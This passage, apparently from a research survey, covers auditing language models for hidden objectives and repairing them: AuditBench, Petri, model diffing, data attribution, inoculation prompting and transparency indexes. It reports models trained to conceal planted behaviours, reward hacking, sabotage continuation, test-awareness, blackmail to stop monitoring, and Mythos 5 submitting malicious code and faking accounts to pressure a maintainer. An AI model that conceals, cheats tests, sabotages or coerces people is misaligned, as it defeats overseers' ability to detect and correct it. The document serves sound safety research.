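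| Throughout training | Monitor activations | Access to the model's internals and tools to interpret them | Concepts missing from the list, and brief signals between sampled tokens |
| Every few checkpoints | Run Obj-Disco several times | Saved checkpoints, reward scores and language-model judges | Incentives with little weight, and goals that earn the same reward as the intended one |

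## Auditing a finished model for the objectives it has learned

Checks during training can miss things, so someone also has to examine the finished model. An auditor may work for the developer, a government institute or a customer, and often had no part in the training. Their access limits what they can try. Some auditors can only talk to the model, while others can also read its activations, compare it with an earlier version or search its training data.

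Access matters most for behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who can only talk to the model will see this favouritism only after claiming to work at Anthropic. If the auditor also had the training data, they could look for the examples that taught the model this behaviour.

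### Talking to the model

Auditors can ask a model about its goals, but it may deny a habit or have no accurate account of it. As with the CoinRun agent, they learn more from situations in which different goals would lead to different actions. Writing thousands of these by hand is slow, so auditors have one language model test another. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how this works in Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released:

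1. A person writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model praises a bad business plan".
2. An auditor model invents the scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the target model calls.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores how far the behaviour appeared.

Unlike SURF, which searches for single prompts, Petri builds whole conversations.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) repeats warnings from Petri's developers that absolute scores are unstable, though comparisons between models remain informative, and that an audit is limited by the quality of its auditor model. A sycophancy score of 2 out of 10 therefore means little unless it is compared with another score, such as a 4 from an earlier version tested on the same scenarios.

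Some programming interfaces let an auditor write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there (prefilling), or have it continue plain text outside any chat. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message. Generating user messages worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, because the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic. An auditing agent with a tool for generating many such messages found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs, while ordinary conversation rarely revealed it.

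### The audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic uses a larger private version of this method before releasing a model. For Opus 4.8, it started with about 1,300 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and had two investigator models pursue each one, making about 2,600 sessions in total. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview and the other was a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be good at drawing out harmful behaviour.

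The scenarios ranged from attempted misuse to routine work. An investigator could write the system prompt, play the users, invent tools, write parts of the target's replies, and return to an earlier point in the session. In some sessions Opus 4.8 worked on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code. Judge models scored each session on several dozen measures.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures and about as well as Mythos Preview. It still occasionally helped simulated users who wanted to build weapons, including biological ones, without an elaborate jailbreak. On contested political questions, its answers could shift towards the view most associated with the language of the question. Anthropic found no sign of a dangerous goal that the model pursued across different situations. Newer models don't always do better in these audits. Anthropic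 later reported that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

The investigators and judges in the main audit were all Claude models. Models from one developer learn from similar data and rewards, so a judge may share the target's faults. If both treat a certain kind of flattery as normal politeness, the judge won't penalize it.

A separate comparison partly answers this worry. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Petri on models from several developers, using 346 scenarios and averaging the scores of three judges (Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Opus 4.8 scored best among publicly available models on nearly all six measures, so its good results probably don't depend on lenient scoring by Claude judges. But the comparison covered only six measures rather than several dozen, and judges from different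 companies can still miss the same problems, just as reward models from different developers penalised hedged answers. Having people read a sample of the transcripts that the judges passed would be a more independent check.

AISI also tested whether Opus 4.8 would sabotage AI safety research, and the model never did so spontaneously. When testers inserted reasoning and actions that began a sabotage attempt, the model continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview.

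### Reading the model's internals

A model's activations may represent a concept that never appears in its answers. An auditor with access to the activations can use several tools. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Goodfire used on preference data, list the features active at each token. A logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Auditors can also add a steering vector, such as one that pushes the model towards honesty, and see whether its answers change.

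One of the AuditBench models was hostile to AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. When an auditing agent could only chat with one version of this model, it identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. An activation oracle raised this to 14 of 16.

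Auditors who can train a copy of the model can test directly for a behaviour they suspect. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) lightly fine-tuned models on examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only a small part of the matrices usually added for fine-tuning. This revealed whether a model already had the behaviour, even when standard tests could not. Auditors need to suspect the behaviour, but they don't need to know what triggers it. In open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, the method also exposed some behaviours that nobody had planted. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

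### AuditBench

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. Such exercises need skilled people, who can't repeat them once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times.

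They began with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, writing code that only passes the tests, and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

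Many of these models revealed their implanted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They either fine-tuned a model on answers with the disclosures edited out, or used a method called KTO that also penalised the original disclosures. They implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and concealed each result in two ways, which gave 56 models.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that each model had a planted behaviour. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the overall results:

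| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the answers. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

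Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, the same tools did worse than chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and then had KTO training. Success on them averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

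Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that wrote code only to pass tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about coding. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to users who were wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs with summaries and 17 without. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of all these tools.

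The success rates overstate how useful the agent would be in practice, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which was right. Every model also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can ignore everything the two versions share. The simplest approach is to have a language model describe how the two versions' answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

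Answers show only the tokens a model chose, while its scores for all possible next tokens can reveal smaller changes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores, called logits, on ordinary web text. For a token $v$ after a passage $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

With the suggested settings, the program looks at the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts. At each position it notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then lists the tokens it noted most often. If the fine-tuning data was about baking, the score for "cake" may rise even in a passage about something else.

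Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of the model from the 2025 game. It had been trained on false claims that reward models favour 52 things, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and then trained to hide what it had learned. The list of tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the claims), and others related to the 52 things, covering at least a third of them. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI", which points to the common theme of pleasing AI reward models.

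The researchers already knew the answers when they matched tokens to claims. They counted "math" as a hit for the claim that reward models give higher scores to responses telling users that mathematics can be difficult, which few auditors would guess from the word alone. The list of tokens is better used as a source of questions to ask the model. The choice of text also matters, because colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

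Auditors can also compare the internals of the base and fine-tuned models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to separate the effects of new training from the effects of new text. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, then adapt the autoencoder in stages, first to the base model run on the fine-tuning data, then to the fine-tuned model run on the old data, and finally to the fine-tuned model run on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last combination probably came from fine-tuning.

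All these comparisons miss faults that both versions share. Ordinary post-training also makes many changes, and the comparisons don't show which ones the developer intended.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Auditors can sometimes trace an unintended behavior directly to an error in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that in 20.3% of the AuditBench transcripts they sampled, the model finished its answer and then made up a reply from the user, which nobody had trained it to do deliberately. Nearly all the affected models had KTO training, and in that data an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst-affected model.

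Usually the auditor has to rank hundreds of thousands of training examples by how much each contributed to a behavior. TURF does this by matching written descriptions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* matches activations instead, and tests the result by retraining. It examines a fault in Olmo 2 7B, an open model. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied with such requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

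Goodfire subtracted the activations for refusing answers from those for complying ones and averaged the differences over 150 prompts. This gives a direction $b$ for the unwanted change. For each training pair, it subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's to get $d$, then ranked the pairs by

$$\frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the pair pushes in exactly the unwanted direction and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs cut them by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language-model judge.

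Other behaviours are much harder to trace to particular training data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, chose seven habits that appeared in Olmo 3 after fine-tuning, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less often. The model also used bold as often as before when they deleted every bold marker from the data.

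Refusal was the exception. This fits Goodfire's result, because the fault in Olmo 2 was a failure to refuse. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits belong to an assistant persona that the model already had and that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Rosser and Lee trained with LoRA on a small sample of the data, so full training might give different results. If they are right, an auditor could search the fine-tuning data for the cause of a habit that the model had before fine-tuning.

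Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model generates its own examples during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model and tried to find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. A method that seems to trace a behaviour to its source may therefore only have found the steps where the model changed most. Obj-Disco avoids this problem because it describes the reward instead of tracing individual steps.

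### Planted and natural behaviours

Most of the evidence that audits work comes from behaviours researchers planted, and these may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training on a single subject leaves clear marks on a model's internals. Kocher and colleagues report that that paper's method did worse once the training data also included unrelated text, as a real developer's would. Diff Mining, which also compares models, held up better.

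Rosser and Lee similarly found that language-model judges could find bad examples mixed into training data but failed on most of Olmo 3's own habits. A model they trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A judge picked out 97% of the bad examples, and retraining without the examples it flagged reduced the rate to zero.

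Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny what they did, while a developer who causes a side effect by accident has no reason to train the model to hide it. SURF found natural failures in nearly every model it tested. The natural faults that are hardest to find are probably those that appear only in unusual settings, such as Opus 4.7's dishonesty while running a simulated business.

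### What a clean audit can rule out

If an auditor runs 2,600 sessions and never sees a certain behaviour, the auditor can be fairly confident that its true rate is below about 0.12%. At a true rate of $p$, the chance of missing the behaviour every time is $(1-p)^{2600}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3/2,600. A rate just under that limit would still mean more than 1,000 cases per million conversations. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, which isn't quite true when two investigators pursue each scenario.

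The limit applies only to situations like the ones in the audit. If no session included a user from Anthropic, 2,600 clean results would be no evidence of whether the model favours Anthropic's staff.

The auditor's skill matters as much as the number of sessions. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective and auditors never raise false alarms, a clean report from an auditor who finds 87% of hidden objectives lowers that chance to about 1.5%. That detection rate is roughly the best AuditBench result on models trained on documents. A clean report from an auditor who finds 22%, the average on the hardest models, lowers the chance only to 8%.

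Models often produce text raising the possibility that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 4.8 did so unprompted in 26.3% of AISI's sabotage tests.

A model can also misbehave seriously after a favourable assessment. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". The following month, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's rating concerned the overall risk of severe harm, so one incident doesn't refute it, but a reader could easily have taken "very low" to mean that the model wouldn't do this.

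AISI then recreated the evaluation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Auditors may therefore be wrong to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence of misalignment.

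## Removing an unwanted objective after it is found

A developer who finds an unwanted objective can go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training data, change the reward, or change how the model interprets its training. Going back is usually the quickest, because the others need more training and so usually reach users only with a later version.

OpenAI had to combine several remedies to deal with ChatGPT's fairly harmless habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt,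 and many uses of "goblin" ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone would have left goblins in the fine-tuning examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. It also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblins. An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

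### Going back to an earlier version

A developer can restore an earlier version of a model without knowing what caused the fault. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025. However, the earlier version may have a milder form of the same fault, as that version of GPT-4o did, and users lose any other improvements from the update.

During a training run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. In the coding experiments by Jose and Stastny, misalignment rose as the model began to cheat on tests, so returning to a checkpoint from before the cheating would probably have removed most of it. But resuming training with the same faulty tests would likely bring the cheating back. The researchers also trained models on a version of the tasks without the loopholes, and these models were less misaligned than the ones that learned to cheat.

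### Removing or balancing examples

Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's wrong denials of true inventions both by removing some of the false-invention examples and by adding examples that confirmed true inventions. The model still rejected most false claims.

They tested the same remedies on a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in over 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When some examples kept the phrase, adding more examples without it made the model use it less often.

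Removal makes the most sense when the examples teach nothing useful. In Tülu 3's data, a parent's question about encouraging a child to read is answered with a short story, and the model learned to answer some simple questions with fiction. The false-invention examples do teach something useful, so balancing them is safer than deleting them all. Removing a whole category of training can also make a model lose some skills. When Anthropic left business training out of Opus 4.8, the model became easier to scam. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the omission probably also weakened its resistance to prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads).

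Sometimes there are no bad examples to remove. Anthropic investigated why Claude models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios and mainly blamed a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. Developers need to add new examples to fill such a gap. Removal can also fail when a habit has many sources, as Rosser and Lee found with Olmo 3.

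### Inoculation prompting

Some flawed data is too useful to discard, and some graders are too expensive to fix. Inoculation prompting lets a developer keep them and change the training prompt instead:

1. Write several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour, or say that it is acceptable.
2. Try them on the starting model and pick one that reliably produces the behaviour.
3. Add it to the training prompts. In fine-tuning, the responses stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers with the instruction in place.
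4. Train as usual.
5. Take the instruction out and test the model on ordinary prompts.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals.

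Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each correct token with strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.95 after the instruction. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes the model to use them.

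An experiment with invented associations supports this. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the one visible test by storing its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model learned to cheat less and wrote more correct programs than when it was trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better at programming than before training, presumably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow the task format.

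Inoculation prompting can also limit emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it on three datasets by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, so this instruction alone would not fix a coding assistant. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that emergent misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

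Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a lot. When a model was learning to agree with users about mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Testing instructions on the starting model helps, but the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The developer also has to know what the behaviour is. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions have worked in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning seems to need specific ones.

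*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a rebuilt version of the mathematics task and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, even when inoculation prevented the bad answer. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Part of the benefit may not depend on what the instruction says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant instructions, such as one giving the model the persona of a chess player, sometimes suppressed the unwanted trait too. A model can associate everything it learns with a fixed training prompt and then show less of it, including wanted traits, when the prompt is removed. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some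 of the unwanted one.

### Teaching the same idea through documents

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the risky training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instead teach the model the same idea beforehand, to protect it during later training that the developer doesn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix faults in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then on the same exploitable coding problems as before.

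The documents appeared to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from Petri conversations, one from the test in which the model can frame a colleague, and one from a scenario where it can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and the five ordinary cheating runs scored 0.25 to 0.36, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). Inoculation prompts, by contrast, had largely prevented the rise in misalignment.

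The blackmail scenario complicates the comparison because the documents raised its score from about 0 to 0.9 before any reinforcement learning. Even without that scenario, the documents made things worse. Learning to cheat raised the average from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on them, and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original model. But the original model's rise was so small that this experiment provides little evidence about how well inoculation prompts would work against severe misalignment. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in other models.

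Training the model on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, made it give more consequentialist answers after it later learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model probably learned in pretraining. They tested one model on one set of tasks and trained only LoRA matrices, so more extensive training might still break the old association. For now, a model's agreement with a new principle is poor evidence that a repair has worked.

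### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this after three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. Its answers were also fine when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

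They also used the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment. The cue was either a request to put the answer in a Python template or, for the code labelled as educational, a note that the user was preparing a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
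| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue brought out bad answers on subjects unrelated to code, including sexist remarks. Training on harmless data afterwards seems to have worked much better than mixing it in, though it did not remove the problem completely.

Inoculation prompting can turn the training instruction into a cue for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. The model then answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt after training.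 Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Far fewer cues triggered the behavior with a different inoculation prompt, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers the model had not written itself. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's false trivia answers, and 11.6% when it was trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers and includes its written reasoning. This may help explain why Anthropic researchers found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. Anthropic now uses inoculation to train Claude.

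Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a small set of added weights trained to produce the bad behaviour. They keep these weights fixed while the model learns the task, then remove them. The method left fewer unexpected cues than inoculation prompting. It also worked for behaviour that no prompt could produce, such as hate speech that the starting model refused to write. Across nine experiments, the adapters offered the best trade-offs between suppressing bad traits and keeping good ones, but the margins of error were wide. A KL penalty did worst overall. Vennemeyer and colleagues had prevented a personality shift with this penalty, but it also holds back good habits that the developer wants the model to apply widely.

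### Testing a repair

The developer should first retest the model on the cases that revealed the fault, along with reworded and new versions of them. A model that used to cheat on coding tests, for example, needs new problems with hidden tests. If the fault was sycophancy, the test should check that the model both stops agreeing with the wrong answer and gives the right one.

The next step is to restore the training context by asking unrelated questions, first in the format of the bad examples, then with the inoculation prompt, its opposite, and harmless prompts that share a few of its words. Outsiders would struggle to guess these cues, but the developer can find them in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original model and to one trained on secure code, and showed that the prompts alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

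Some tests should use the question alone, because extra text can hide a fault. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when the prompt began with other examples, even examples that denied false inventions. Detecting rare faults also takes many samples. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned under a cue, a test of 100 answers will miss the problem about two times in three, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 730 answers.

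The developer also has to check whether the repair damaged other behavior. A model that no longer denies true inventions should still reject false ones, and an inoculated model should still refuse harmful requests. The tests should cover agents using tools as well as chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chats removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some agent tasks.

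### Choosing a remedy

If a fault is harming people, going back is usually the best start, provided the earlier version doesn't share the fault. The lasting repair depends on the cause:

| Remedy | When it fits | Main cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | A recent update caused the fault | Loses the update's improvements | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Instruction in the system prompt | The fault is mild, or the cause is still unknown | The model keeps the habit | Almost immediate |
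| Remove examples | The examples teach little of value | Retraining, and perhaps lost skills | Next training run |
| Add examples | A useful lesson went too far, or the training had a gap | Writing good examples and retraining | Next training run |
| Change the reward | The grader favours the behaviour | A better grader and more reinforcement learning | Next training run |
| Inoculation prompt | The data or grader is flawed but too useful to drop | Possible hidden cues, so more testing | Next training run |

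Inoculation is easy to add to a planned training run, and Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they used it on clean data. It is therefore a sensible precaution when a developer expects some cheating but can't find every loophole. If the developer knows which examples or rewards are at fault, fixing them is better, because the model then has less bad behaviour to learn under any prompt.

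## Documenting rewards, data and metrics for developers and users

When a company repairs or updates a model, developers who build products on it need to foresee how it will behave in those products. A firm that uses Claude to negotiate with suppliers, for example, would want to know that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and found that this made it less honest. Users need less detail, but they should be able to find out what a company tuned its assistant to favour. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend can judge the answer better if they know that the company rewards the chatbot for answers people like. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that consumers need transparency to seek redress for harm.

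### What each kind of document reveals

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the people who make a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. A datasheet for coconot could have recorded that its examples about false inventions always ended in a denial, the pattern that led Tülu 3 to deny true inventions, but only if the dataset's makers had noticed the pattern. A datasheet also covers only one dataset, whereas many side effects depend on the mix of datasets. For example, formal wording made Tülu 3 write unrequested code because such wording was concentrated in a coding dataset, and nobody could have seen that concentration from that dataset alone.

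Reward Reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, document the scores used to train a system instead of the examples. The system's designers write down what it optimises, why they chose that target over the alternatives, and how they will tell whether it is working. After release, they log every change. Gilbert and colleagues used Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 as an example. The log matters most for models like GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept retraining with new rewards under the same name.

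OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe the intended objective, which helps people tell a fault from a design decision. GPT-4o's flattery, for instance, was clearly a fault, because the Model Spec discouraged it. But a specification doesn't show which rewards the company used or how closely the model follows the text. When Gaebler and colleagues gave Claude's constitution to three models, the models differed on whether to reward sycophancy.

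When Anthropic released Claude's constitution, it promised to be open about where Claude diverges from it, and it tries to measure that gap. It scored Opus 4.8's adherence on 15 dimensions, including honesty and harm avoidance, and the model did better than any earlier model on eight of them. Companies sometimes also explain a single trait. Fortune (2025) covered a post in which Anthropic described training Claude for "political even-handedness", while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". The post was useful to customers, but companies have more reason to publicise a trait they want credit for than one that appeared by accident.

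System cards mainly report a finished model's test results. OpenAI publishes them for major launches, so release notes may be the only documentation users get for a smaller update. OpenAI admitted that its notes for the April 2025 GPT-4o update contained too little information. It also had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

Open releases reveal the most. Because Ai2 published the data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, outsiders could search it for the causes of the models' habits. Few developers publish this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

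Even full access doesn't make side effects obvious, as Ye and colleagues found when they asked experts to predict them. For reinforcement learning, outsiders need the graders as well as the prompts, and preferably a sample of the answers the model wrote during training.

### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on their main model and found an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of that fall could come from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new, others had become stricter, and the list of companies had changed. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation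 Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Companies are much more open about how they want a model to behave than about the data they trained it on. The table compares the Index's four indicators for model behaviour, which include permitted behaviours and the system prompt, with its twelve indicators for how companies acquired data.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Behaviour indicators met | Data acquisition indicators met |
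|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 75% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 17% |
| Meta | 31 | 75% | 33% |
| xAI | 14 | 75% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 67% | 31% |

IBM, Google, Meta and OpenAI prepared their own reports, while the Index team compiled the first drafts for the other three companies. Companies that write their own reports can add information they had never published, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written its own.

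The indicator most relevant to rewards is "model objectives", which a company meets by describing the purpose of each training stage. Only about half the companies met it, fewer than in earlier years. Meta described its training stages and objectives for an earlier model but not for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no answer for o3, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records Anthropic's answer for Claude 4, that each stage has "numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out".

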